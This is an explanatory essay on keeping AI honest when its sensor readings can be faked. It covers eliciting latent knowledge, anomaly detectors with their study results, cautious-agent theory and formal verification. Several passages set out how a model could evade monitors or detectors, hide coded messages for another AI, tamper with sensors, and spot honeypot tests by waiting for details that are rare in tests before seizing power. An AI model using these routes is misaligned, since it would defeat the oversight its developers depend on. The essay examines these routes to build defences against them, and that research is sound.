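To apply the penalty, the owners need to measure how much the world has changed. They can't observe the world directly, so they would have to use changes in the predictor's internal state. But if the predictor describes the world in sentences, adding "not" to "The diamond is in the vault" barely changes its internal state, even though the new sentence describes a completely different situation. The direct translator has to reverse its answer, so it receives a penalty, and a human simulator could easily receive a smaller one.

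The owners could try to make the predictor use a smoother description, but there may not be one. A slightly harder push can send a ball over a ridge instead of back down, so where the ball ends up can change abruptly even if the push is described smoothly.

Other proposals rewarded the reporter for giving different answers in different worlds that produce the same video. The human simulator gives the same answer in all such worlds, but it can earn the reward by guessing, using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding only answers that help a second AI, for instance to work out the predictor's internal state. But the reporter could then hide coded information for the second AI in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

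Another approach starts with a simple predictor, for which honest translation may be the easiest way to answer, and updates the reporter in small steps as the predictor improves. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each update is small. The approach can fail if the predictor acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a predictor that follows every cell could later learn to follow the moving patterns known as gliders. A reporter that translates facts about cells would then need a new translation for gliders. Adding a human simulator for the new part may be simpler, and the reporter would then be honest about some things and not others.

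Most of these counterexamples assume that working out what a person would believe is simpler or faster than translating what the predictor represents. Nobody has shown this for real models. The assumption seems more likely to hold for a predictor that uses concepts people don't have, since translation would take more work while people's beliefs would be no harder to simulate.

### Good readings for an unusual reason

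*Mechanistic anomaly detection* checks whether the model predicts a good reading for the usual reason, without translating its internal activity into an account of what happened in the vault. The owners collect plans that they understand and trust, and record the model's internal activity when it predicts a picture of a diamond for these plans. If a new plan leads to the same prediction through unusual internal activity, they reject it or investigate.

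Ordinarily, the model predicts an image of a diamond because it represents a diamond on the pedestal. If the plan is to play old footage, it predicts the same image because of something it represents about a cable. A detector might pick up this difference even if no one knows which part of the model represents the diamond or the cable.

The owners can do this without examples of successful fakes, which they couldn't identify anyway. But honest plans can also produce good readings for new reasons, such as when an AI invents a better lock. A detector that rejected everything new would make the AI much less useful.

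The method can guarantee safety only if faked readings always come from a different mechanism than genuine ones, and some practical procedure can tell the two mechanisms apart. ARC hoped to prove both. Christiano's main reason for doubting the second is the Fermat test for prime numbers.

### Two ways to pass a test for primes

A number n passes the Fermat test for a if aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. The composite number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 and the prime 563 both pass for every a. Both results follow from Fermat's theorem that if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p.

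For 563, one application is enough. Dividing a^562 by 563 leaves 1, so a^563 leaves a.

For 561, the theorem applies separately to each of the three factors:

- a² leaves 1 when divided by 3. Since 560 = 2 × 280, a^560 also leaves 1.
- a^10 leaves 1 when divided by 11. Since 560 = 10 × 56, a^560 also leaves 1.
- a^16 leaves 1 when divided by 17. Since 560 = 16 × 35, a^560 also leaves 1.

Multiplying by a once more shows that a^561 and a leave the same remainder when divided by 3, by 11 and by 17. (If one of these primes divides a, both remainders are 0.) Therefore a^561 − a is divisible by all three primes, and hence by 561, so 561 passes the test.

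The first number passes the test because it has no smaller factors, and the second passes because its factors happen to be related in the right way. But the test does the same kind of calculation for both, and no step records whether n has factors.

This hardly matters for numbers picked at random, because there are 168 primes below 1,000 and 561 is the only other number in that range, apart from 1, that passes for every a. But suppose someone uses a computer to search for a prime whose digits add up to 12, with the Fermat test deciding what is prime. No such prime exists, because every number whose digits add up to 12 is divisible by 3. The computer rejects 39, 48, 57 and many more, and keeps searching until it reaches 561, which passes the test without being prime.

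In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to sensors that show smiling faces, and "prime" corresponds to the idea of a happy person, which explains why the faces usually appear. The number 561 corresponds to sensor tampering. The condition on the digits corresponds to a hard task, where an AI searches until it finds actions that lead to smiling faces.

If a predictor's concept of "happy person" were like the Fermat test, nothing in it would distinguish real smiles from fake ones, so a reporter would have no difference to translate. Christiano finds this extremely weird, since the AI would competently take power from people without, in some sense, knowing that it was doing so. He warns against setting the problem aside by saying that such an AI was still honest, because that relies on a word as vague as "knowledge".

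### A one-in-five guess

The Rabin–Miller test can tell 561 from a prime, so primality isn't a real counterexample. When Christiano wrote the post in December 2022, he didn't know of any calculation in which two clearly different mechanisms gave the same result and nobody had an efficient way to tell them apart. Even so, he saw only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

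One reason is that the claim would apply to every possible calculation and would have consequences for number theory as well as neural networks. The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence for the claim, partly because nobody has defined "different mechanisms" precisely enough for others to search for one.

The other reason is that a procedure can exist without training ever finding it. Rabin–Miller is more complicated than the Fermat test, so a learning process that found the Fermat test might never find Rabin–Miller. Christiano would be more optimistic if the stronger test could be described as a small change to the weaker one, such as "choose these parts at random".

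If the claim is false, several other approaches to safety also run into problems. Rewarding a reporter for honesty wouldn't help, because training can't find an honest reporter if no efficient one exists. Studying the model's internals wouldn't help either, because someone can understand every step of the Fermat test and still not know whether a number that passed is prime. In debate, where AI systems argue before a human judge, the debaters might depend on the same opaque predictors. Christiano thinks debate may then just produce weaker systems, which is a safer way to fail, though it could give an advantage to developers who take more risks.

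He suggests two approaches besides hardening the sensors. If random or merely competent actions almost never fool the sensors, then a system that proposes actions that do fool them must be aiming to, and the owners might detect that aim in the proposer even if the predictor can't tell a fake from the real thing. They could also keep measuring how hard it is to train a model to answer plain questions about what is in the room, and treat it as a warning if this becomes much harder as models improve. Neither method is worked out, but he thinks that even if the claim is false, people might be able to manage the problem for a long time, perhaps with systems well beyond human ability.

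### Four sets of faked measurements

The experiments so far have been much smaller. Roger and colleagues built four collections of text, including the vault programs described earlier. Each has a *trusted* set, in which the measurements are always right, and an *untrusted* set, which includes some *fake positives*. In a fake positive, every measurement is good but the desired outcome didn't happen. The detectors could train on the untrusted examples and their measurements but had no labels showing which ones were fake.

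| Collection | What the model reads | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | A short program about a diamond | Shine, hardness and printed description | A rock and altered functions replace the diamond |
| Stories | An AI's plan to earn a sum of money | An auditor's checks of the bank's website, the bank by phone, and the transactions | The AI forges the website and the records |
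| Text properties | A text and conditional instructions for editing it | Whether the edited text has three features | Other instructions add similar features |
| Programming | A program with 5 to 10 tests | The test results | A wrong program passes every test |

The stories describe plans but not their outcomes. GPT-4 wrote the stories, predicted what the auditor would find, and decided whether the AI had really earned the money, so the "truth" in this collection is GPT-4's judgment.

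Roger and colleagues scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it would rate a random honest success above a random fake. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The most promising method uses failed attempts to fake sensor readings. If a thief fools one camera but not the other, the two pictures conflict. Roger and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that runs on a model's internal activity, to separate examples with conflicting measurements from trusted ones. They then applied it to examples where every measurement was good, hoping that successful tampering would look like failed tampering inside the model. A second method, the *dirtiness probe*, learned to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the theory that fakes would look more unusual than real successes.

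On the vault programs, the first probe scored 0.93 and the second 0.91. With a cut-off meant to let through 5% of fakes, they let through 3.8% and 3.5%. Both did about as well on programs with kinds of action missing from their training data. A third method scored 0.89, but Roger and colleagues found that half of it alone scored 0.90, so the theory behind the method probably doesn't explain why it works.

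The other collections were harder. On the stories, the first probe again did best but was far from perfect, and probes trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fakes *above* honest successes. On the text properties, the first probe beat the simple methods but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. On the programming problems, nothing clearly beat the simplest methods. Roger and colleagues consider the vault programs the least realistic of the four and the programming problems the closest to what developers will soon face. The high scores on the vault programs are therefore the least informative about practice, although the models in the programming experiment also struggled to predict the test results.

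In a variant of the stories that included an explicit statement of whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, the best probe stopped working. Roger and colleagues think that such a probe may learn whether the overseer would find evidence, rather than whether anyone tampered, which would make it an experimental example of the human simulator. The probe was trained on cases in which tampering left visible signs, and either interpretation fits those cases equally well.

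### Right answers from the wrong method

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detection more directly in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions as well as they could if the prompt contained a name from one list, such as "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained a name from another list, such as "Bob". The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer.

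The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names. They were then tested on picking out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names. One typical detector averages the model's internal activity over the normal examples and measures how far each new example is from that average, relative to how much the normal examples vary.

An earlier version of the test had only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could score well just by reacting to any name other than Alice. When Johnston and colleagues used more names, detection got worse on most tasks, often by a lot.

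The table shows AUROC scores for four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

On arithmetic, the best detectors were nearly perfect, although the questions were harder than any they had trained on. On sentiment, the average detector was no better than chance, even though both models had clearly learned to behave in two different ways. The result for Llama on city populations is partly an accident of the data. The correct answer was "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, so even honest answers looked unlike the training examples. But the owners of a vault would also face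 differences like this between easy and hard cases, and they wouldn't know in advance which ones mattered.

Averaged over tasks, the best detector that used only trusted data scored 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors that could also study the unlabelled test examples scored higher, at 0.94 and 0.79. Johnston and colleagues compare having access to those examples to a situation where developers can let some failures happen and use them to improve the detector. An owner who needs to catch the first theft can use only the detectors that rely on trusted data.

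The most encouraging result is that the best detector on Mistral still scored 0.93 on questions where the careful method and the faulty rule give the same answer. A model's internal activity can therefore show that a correct answer came from the wrong method, which is what anomaly detection has to do, though some of the signal may come from the names.

Using many detectors helped less than one might expect. Those based on the model's internal activity mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, and their scores had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Detectors based on how strongly different parts of the model affect its answer were more independent, but a simple combination of the two kinds didn't improve the results.

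Llama, the more capable of the two models, was harder to monitor. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and an earlier study found the opposite, that larger models made unusual requests easier to detect. Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple detectors may be useful when mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and better tests of them.

### How accurate a detector has to be

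Scores like these are hard to interpret without knowing how common fakes are. In the earlier calculation for the hard task, the plans that looked good included about a thousand fakes for every honest one. Suppose a detector catches 96% of fakes, roughly what the best probes caught on the vault programs, and wrongly flags 20% of honest plans.

Given a thousand fakes and one honest plan, the detector passes about 40 of the fakes on average and has an 80% chance of passing the honest plan. If the AI carries out the first plan that looks good and passes the detector, that plan has about a 2% chance of being honest, compared with 0.1% without the detector. To raise that chance to 50%, the detector would have to miss no more than 1 fake in 1,250.

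The same detector does very well on the easy task, but the owners were already fairly safe there because honest plans outnumber fakes by a thousand to one. Only about 1 in 20,000 of the plans that passed the detector would be fake.

The owners would do better to track how often the detector flags a plan. On the easy task it would flag about 20% of the good-looking plans, almost all of them false alarms. On the hard task it would flag about 96%. The owners could take the jump as a sign that most of the good-looking plans for their task are fakes, and stop the search instead of continuing until a plan passes. Even a fairly weak detector can therefore give a strong warning, as long as nobody uses it only to discard flagged plans and ask for more.

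This depends on the detector making errors at similar rates on both tasks. If honest solutions to hard problems are unusual, the detector may flag nearly all of those too, and a high alarm rate would then show only that the task is new.

### Training a model against its detector

Both studies used fixed examples, so no AI had tried to get past the detectors. The scores measure how well the detectors catch fakes that nobody selected for being hard to detect.

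Once the owners reward an AI for satisfying a detector, the detector's output becomes another sensor reading, which the AI can improve either by being honest or by producing fakes that the detector misses. The earlier argument about which is easier to find applies here too.

What the training changes also matters. If the owners keep the predictor fixed and only search over plans, a fake gets past the detector when it happens to cause normal-looking activity in a model that hasn't been altered to hide it. If training also adjusts the model that the detector reads, it can improve the score in a second way, by keeping the same plan and changing how the model represents it internally until the detector no longer reacts.

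The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest produced a theoretical version of this. Some entrants proposed identifying the human simulator by the model it must contain of how people form beliefs. They would penalise any reporter that another AI could easily adapt to predict human behaviour. ARC replied that a reporter could run the same simulation in a scrambled form that is useless for any other purpose. If human simulation is much simpler than honest translation, even the scrambled version could be simpler than honest translation, so training might still produce it.

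The evidence from trained systems is limited. In the experiments that METR cites, models learned to evade a monitor that read their written reasoning. A model's internal activity may be harder to disguise than its words, because the model needs that activity to do the task, but these experiments don't show how much harder. Detectors can also fail when models are under no pressure to evade them, as happened with the one that Wen and colleagues tried.

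A detector can also run short of training data. The best probe from Roger and colleagues learns from failed fakes, in which the sensors disagree. An AI penalised in training for conflicting measurements will produce fewer of these, and the remaining fakes may be the ones in which every sensor agrees. To get more examples, Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering themselves, or that developers could train a copy of the model to tamper in a safer environment.

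Owners could also leave one detector out of training and use it only as a check. This works best if the spare detector relies on different signs from the one used in training. Most of the detectors in Johnston and colleagues' study agreed closely, so a model that had learned to evade one of them might well evade the spare too.

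## Acting safely when a dangerous world cannot be excluded

Detectors, votes and tags may all fail to show what is in the vault, and the AI that runs the building may be uncertain too, but it still has to choose its next action. Suppose it is about to open a valve, and its readings fit two worlds equally well. In one world the valve lets cool air into a warm room, and in the other it fills the room with gas while a guard is inside. Opening the valve would reveal which world the AI is in, but it might kill the guard.

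Here the AI lacks one fact, and the sensor reading that would supply it comes too late. Nobody has faked anything, and the AI may have exactly the goals its owners intended.

### One irreversible choice

A *trap* is a state that permanently ruins an agent's prospects. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines it using regret, the shortfall from what the best policy would earn. An agent that can recover from its mistakes may accumulate regret more and more slowly as it learns, but once it enters a trap, its regret must grow in proportion to time.

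For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it earns 0 forever, so an agent that makes this mistake early loses almost a million in reward over a million steps. In a second environment, which looks the same at the start, a and b are swapped. Without other information, no algorithm can do well in both.

Marcus Hutter gave a similar example in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent's first output, 0 or 1, determines all its later rewards. In one environment, 0 leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 at every step, and 1 leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 at every step. In the other environment, the outcomes are swapped. Over T steps, an agent that starts with 0 earns T in the first environment and nothing in the second. An agent that tosses a coin earns T/2 on average in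 either environment, and no agent can guarantee a higher average.

The agent in the mirror proof could never learn which environment it was in. Here the agent learns this from its first reward, but by then it can no longer use the information.

Hutter also suggests a more forgiving measure, which counts the first choice as one wrong decision instead of T lost rewards. He thinks it unfair to blame someone too much for a single mistake they had too little information to avoid. This is a reasonable measure of intelligence, but it doesn't help the guard.

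### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that meet a similarly lenient standard. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. An agent in a trap meets this standard because no policy could do better from there.

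They prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer gets recurring opportunities to destroy itself. Almost anyone who can act freely in the real world could find a way to destroy themselves, so an incapacitated agent has probably lost most of its abilities.

To see why, suppose that an agent pulls a red lever 100 times, gets nothing, and never pulls it again. Now imagine a second environment that is identical until the 101st pull, after which every reward is the highest possible forever. The agent has the same history in both environments, so it never pulls the lever again in the second one either. It misses those rewards and therefore isn't asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies to any number of pulls and to any plan that a computer could carry out, so an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every plan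 for as long as it has opportunities to.

One of those plans may be dangerous. If it has a 1% chance of destroying the agent on each attempt, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings almost maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. It also covers only agents guaranteed to succeed in every environment a computer could simulate, a far stronger guarantee than any engineer needs. It gives no time limit, so the agent might do useful work for centuries before it is destroyed. But the theorem applies to any event that the agent's full history would reveal, so it could be about a disaster for people instead of the agent's destruction.

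Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Everitt and colleagues' result about decoupled reports depends on this assumption. Other researchers assume that the environment resets after each attempt. A simulator can be reset, but Kosoy points out that training in one doesn't suit surgery or an expensive spacecraft if the simulation leaves out details that matter.

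### Why an agent can't be cautious about every world

An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee and exploring less. AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal Bayesian agent, may stop exploring once the likely benefit is too small. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always pays 1/2. A second action pays nothing at first but might start paying 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the second action will never pay. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, this probability rises to 102/103, and trying again is no longer worth giving up the safe reward.

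One of the paper's authors had a similar problem as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

The point at which a Bayesian agent stops exploring depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad prior can make AIXI follow almost any fixed set of rules. The prior gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the rules but sends the agent to hell the first time it disobeys.

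Suppose the agent gives this world a probability of 91% and expects to earn 0.3 per step by obeying. Disobeying earns nothing if the threat is real and at most 1 per step if it is false, so the expected reward from disobeying is at most 0.09 per step, and the agent obeys. As long as it does, both worlds produce the same readings, so it never finds out whether the threat was real. This could happen even if the rules tell it to do nothing.

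One might hope to avoid choosing a prior by telling the agent never to take an action that is catastrophic in *any* world that fits its readings. But the same readings may also fit a world in which inaction kills people:

| World | The AI opens the valve | The AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe carries air | The room cools | The room stays warm |
| The pipe carries gas | The guard suffocates | The guard is fine |
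| The pipe carries air and a boiler is overheating | The boiler cools | The boiler explodes and kills people |

Each choice is catastrophic in at least one world, so the rule forbids both. Adding more choices doesn't help, because for any choice, including switching the AI off, someone can describe a world that fits the readings and in which that choice is catastrophic.

People would usually say that leaving the valve alone is safer. They may well be right, but they are judging by probability, since boilers rarely explode without warning. A cautious agent needs a similar judgement. Either its prior must make some worlds too unlikely to worry about, as in the Bayesian reply to the sceptic, or its designers must leave those worlds out.

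### Assuming the worst and asking a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a cautious agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold, β. It then picks the policy whose worst case across those models is best. With β at 95%, it ignores the least likely models, which together have a probability of at most 5%.

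Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can also hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a system that people already trust. The more reward the mentor might get compared with the agent's own worst case, the more likely the agent is to defer. If every action might lead to zero reward forever, the agent always defers to the mentor.

In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that is simple enough for the agent's models to describe:

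> P(the agent never causes the event first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × p)

Here p is the prior probability of the true model. The proof uses a second model, which matches the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. The number c is the second model's prior probability divided by p. Until the event happens, both models fit the readings equally well, so the readings never rule out the second one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps taking the second model into account, so it avoids the event or leaves the decision to the mentor.

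This guarantee doesn't require a sensor that detects harm. If the vault's AI has never ordered a glass copy of the diamond, it has a reason to avoid ordering one because the action would be new, even if no camera would ever show the theft. The AI's designers don't have to list glass copies among the things to avoid.

But β may have to be extremely high. If p is 1% and c is 0.1%, the agent needs a β of at least 99.99999% to get a 99% guarantee. The designers can raise p by letting the mentor make many decisions first, because the true model usually gains probability as evidence comes in. But c stays small for events that are complicated to describe.

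The readings also limit what counts as a new event, because the theorem defines events by the agent's history of actions and readings. Suppose the mentor once opened the door for a cleaner, and a thief now arrives who looks exactly the same. "Opening the door for someone who looks like this" has already happened, so it is not a new event. The theorem still covers a description that singles out this visit by its exact time, but the guarantee weakens as the description gets more complicated.

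The guarantee also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that the mentor won't cause the catastrophe. Nobody could run the agent with a rich set of models, because the calculations would take far too long. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the agent's caution.

It is easier to trust a mentor to act safely than to trust an overseer to judge plans. Cohen and colleagues observe that people may never carry out some dangerous sequences of actions because these are complicated and unfamiliar, even if people wouldn't recognise the danger. The vault's owners would probably never think of an elaborate scheme to swap the diamond, but they might approve one that produced good footage.

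But this safety limits what the agent can do. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, under similar conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take. The agent can still do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the agent learns to prefer the one with the higher reward. For tasks that no person knows how to do, however, the agent may avoid the very actions that would be useful.

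### Delegating steps that might be traps

Kosoy also relies on a human or other advisor, but derives a limit on total regret instead of a guarantee about the distant future. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it. It picks one at random, favoring more probable ones, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while before picking again. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If the advisor would never take that action under at least one of them, the learner lets the advisor choose.

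In the example with actions a and b, the learner starts by delegating, because each action is a trap under one of its hypotheses. If the advisor takes a, the learner can infer that b is the trap, since a competent advisor would never take a if a were the trap. The learner can then act alone. Without the advisor, it could have found out which action was the trap only by risking the trap.

The learner needs help less often as it plans further ahead. If its planning horizon becomes 16 times as long, the limit on the number of decisions it delegates only doubles. The limit on its total regret grows by a factor of about 8, so the limit on its average regret per step halves. Both limits also grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. Ten times as many hypotheses can make the limit on total regret more than thirty times as high.

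The advisor must never enter a trap and must have some minimum chance of taking the best action in every situation. The true hypothesis must be on the list. The learner also observes the state of the world directly and is unsure only about what its actions will do. It therefore never faces two states that look alike, such as a vault with the diamond and one with a glass copy. An advisor who wrongly believes that the pipe carries air would open the valve, and the learner would conclude that this was safe.

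### Bounding the probability of harm

Another cautious approach is to check each proposed action and block it if it might be too dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to consulting a committee of wise people with different theories of the world, one of whom is right. The majority may be wrong about the danger, but an action is safe enough if even the most worried member thinks so.

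Since some theories fit the evidence better than others, the method listens only to plausible ones. It ranks them by probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Suppose that three theories have these probabilities, and α is 5%:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm it predicts | Plausible? |
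|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe carries air | 90% | 0.1% | Yes |
| The pipe may leak | 9% | 20% | Yes |
| The pipe carries gas | 1% | 100% | No |

The average prediction is about a 2.9% chance of harm, but the cautious estimate is 20%. If α were 0.5%, the third theory would also count as plausible, and the cautious estimate would rise to 100%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the cautious estimate is never too low, however long the system runs, with probability at least 1 − δ. But nobody knows which theory is true, so the designers have to guess how small its prior probability might be. If that prior is 1 in 100, 95% confidence requires α below 1 in 2,000. If it is 1 in a million, α must be below 1 in 20 million, which may let many far-fetched theories block an action.

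The same trade-off appeared in a simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a certain level blew up the machine, killing the agent. This was meant to represent conflicts such as profit versus safety. With a very low α, the method blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a high α, the agent often died. At intermediate values, the method did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

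Even a correct limit on the risk of each action may not be enough, because risks add up. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of killing it, has about a 93% chance of dying.

The method also needs a record of harm, which may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm happens with one that predicts when the record will show harm. As long as the record is accurate, the theories make the same predictions, so the evidence can't favour either. The first time harm happens and the record misses it, the evidence favours the second theory, which is the wrong one. If the two theories started out equally probable, and the correct one gave the false record a 1% chance while the other gave it 99%, the odds would now be 99 to 1 in favour of the wrong theory.

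Cohen's agent ran an experiment to resolve the same ambiguity about the number on the box, but a cautious system doesn't have to resolve it. With a low enough α, both theories almost certainly stay plausible until the record first fails. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the record as harm, the system can block the first attempt to tamper. This is one of the most direct answers to the worry about faked readings, because it needs no evidence favouring the correct theory.

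This approach still requires that the system consider the correct theory and give it a reasonable prior probability, and that the theory predict that the proposed action would tamper with the record. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to stop the agent that proposes actions from finding loopholes in the harm estimate, which in practice would come from an imperfect neural network.

### Proofs about a model of the world

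Engineers rarely rely on tests alone for an aircraft or a nuclear power plant. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want similar standards for powerful AI. Their approach has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that people will accept
- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

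About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from Level 0, where there is no explicit model, to Level 5, where the proof needs no model because it covers every possible world. A Level 5 proof that the staff will be safe would refute Yudkowsky, but the valve example shows why nobody should expect one. Proofs about people in a building have to exclude some possible worlds, so the owners need evidence that the real world isn't one of those.

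At Level 4, the model follows from the laws of physics, which no AI can change. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that even perfect physics isn't enough, since whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physics alone. Similarly, optics can predict what a camera will show if there is a glass copy on the pedestal, but the owners need readings to find out whether there is one.

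So the argument still partly applies to the proofs, but they can make the owners much safer. The owners can inspect the building and test their model before the AI has any control, while a convincing fake is still unlikely. If the model includes the cameras and cables, the verifier can also check that none of the AI's permitted actions could tamper with them. The main remaining danger then comes from whatever the model leaves out.

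Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include its own uncertainty. Suppose it has at most a one in a million chance of being wrong at each step. A policy that is safe according to the model would have at least a 99% chance of being safe in reality for 10,000 steps, but for a million steps the guarantee falls to about 37%. The limit on the model's error also has to hold for the actions the AI chooses, since a search for plans that pass the verifier may favour plans the model is wrong about.

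They give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The first reply is convincing. The second shows only that the AI might have such a model, not that people could understand or check it, which is the same problem the vault's owners face.

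*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, names two critiques as the most substantial: a written one by Andrew Dickson about the limits of formal verification, and a talk in which Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the method overrated. Much of the dispute concerns *sound over-approximations*, models that include everything the real system could do, and possibly more. One comment on the post calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible", and another asks how anyone could produce one for human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and proving that the AI is safe for all of them. But if the set includes everything a person might do after an AI has manipulated them, few useful actions may be provably safe.

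Monitoring a system while it runs can be useful even if its designers have a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model, and monitoring can show that the model has stopped fitting the world. So the critic who used the word "risible" isn't quite right to argue that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But because a monitor is another set of sensors, it defends well against accidental errors in the model and less well against an AI that has found a way to fool it. Other critics accuse the approach's supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. The forum user Agustin_Martinez_Suñe answers that the aim is to quantify the risk, not to eliminate it.

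Researchers are still working on models that an agent can learn and a verifier can check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model from experience and build a simpler, symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. Earlier work suggests that designers can measure how far the simplified model departs from the original. That would help them detect mistakes introduced by the simplification, but if the agent learned from false readings, both versions could contain the same error.

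Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe. Mistakes can enter through the observations, the model's memory or the way it evaluates plans, and they can persist when the model learns from the results.

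## Whether an AI can tell a test from the real world

Developers also fake readings when they test a model before release. They put it in invented situations, such as a made-up company with made-up emails and an easy chance to steal something, and watch what it does. Testers call this kind of trap a *honeypot*. Here the AI, rather than the developers, has only readings to go on, because the developers choose the state s and the model sees only O_A(s).

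If any reading can come from a staged environment, a model can never rule out that it is being tested, which some people find hopeful.

### Traps that look like the real thing

In point 3 of his essay, Yudkowsky argues that people must get a dangerous AI right on the "first critical try", because a mistake at that level kills everyone, leaving nobody to try again. Noosphere89 (2024), in *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, replies that developers can rehearse. If honeypots are practically indistinguishable from reality, an AI that tries to seize power almost certainly doesn't know whether its opportunity is real. Noosphere89 takes up a proposal to train AI in a simulated world that differs from ours in a few details. It might, for example, contain software flaws already fixed in reality, so a takeover would look promising to the AI but wouldn't work outside the simulation.

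Such tests could reveal bad conduct, if the AI misbehaves during one, or deter it, if the AI suspects it is being tested. Suppose that 99 of every 100 opportunities to seize power are honeypots and the AI can't tell which. If it takes the first opportunity it gets, developers have a 99% chance of catching it in a test. If it holds back for fear of a test, it also holds back when the opportunity is real.

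It also doesn't matter how often the AI suspects a test. Igor Ivanov, who designs such tests, considers it acceptable if models expect tests during real use, as long as they can't tell the two apart. Their behavior in tests is then a fair sample of their behavior in real use. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 opportunities, 3,000 tests have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

The argument weakens quickly if the model can recognise some of the tests. Suppose it recognises nine out of ten and behaves well in those. Only about 300 of the 3,000 tests could then catch it, and the chance that any of them does falls to about 26%. A patient model could do better still by waiting for a detail that is common in reality and rare in tests. Suppose the detail appears in half of all real opportunities but in only 1 of every 10,000 honeypots. Even if 99% of the model's opportunities are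 honeypots, by Bayes' theorem an opportunity with that detail has a 98% chance of being real.

The hopeful argument also holds only if fear of being tested improves the AI's behaviour and developers fix the cause of any misconduct they catch. If they only train the model until it passes the tests, they may teach it to recognise honeypots.

### What gives a test away

To fool a model completely, the builder of a test has to get every detail right, because the model can detect the test from a single mistake. If a scene has 50 details that a model might check and the builder gets each one right 99% of the time, the scene is flawless about 60% of the time. With 200 details, that falls to 13%.

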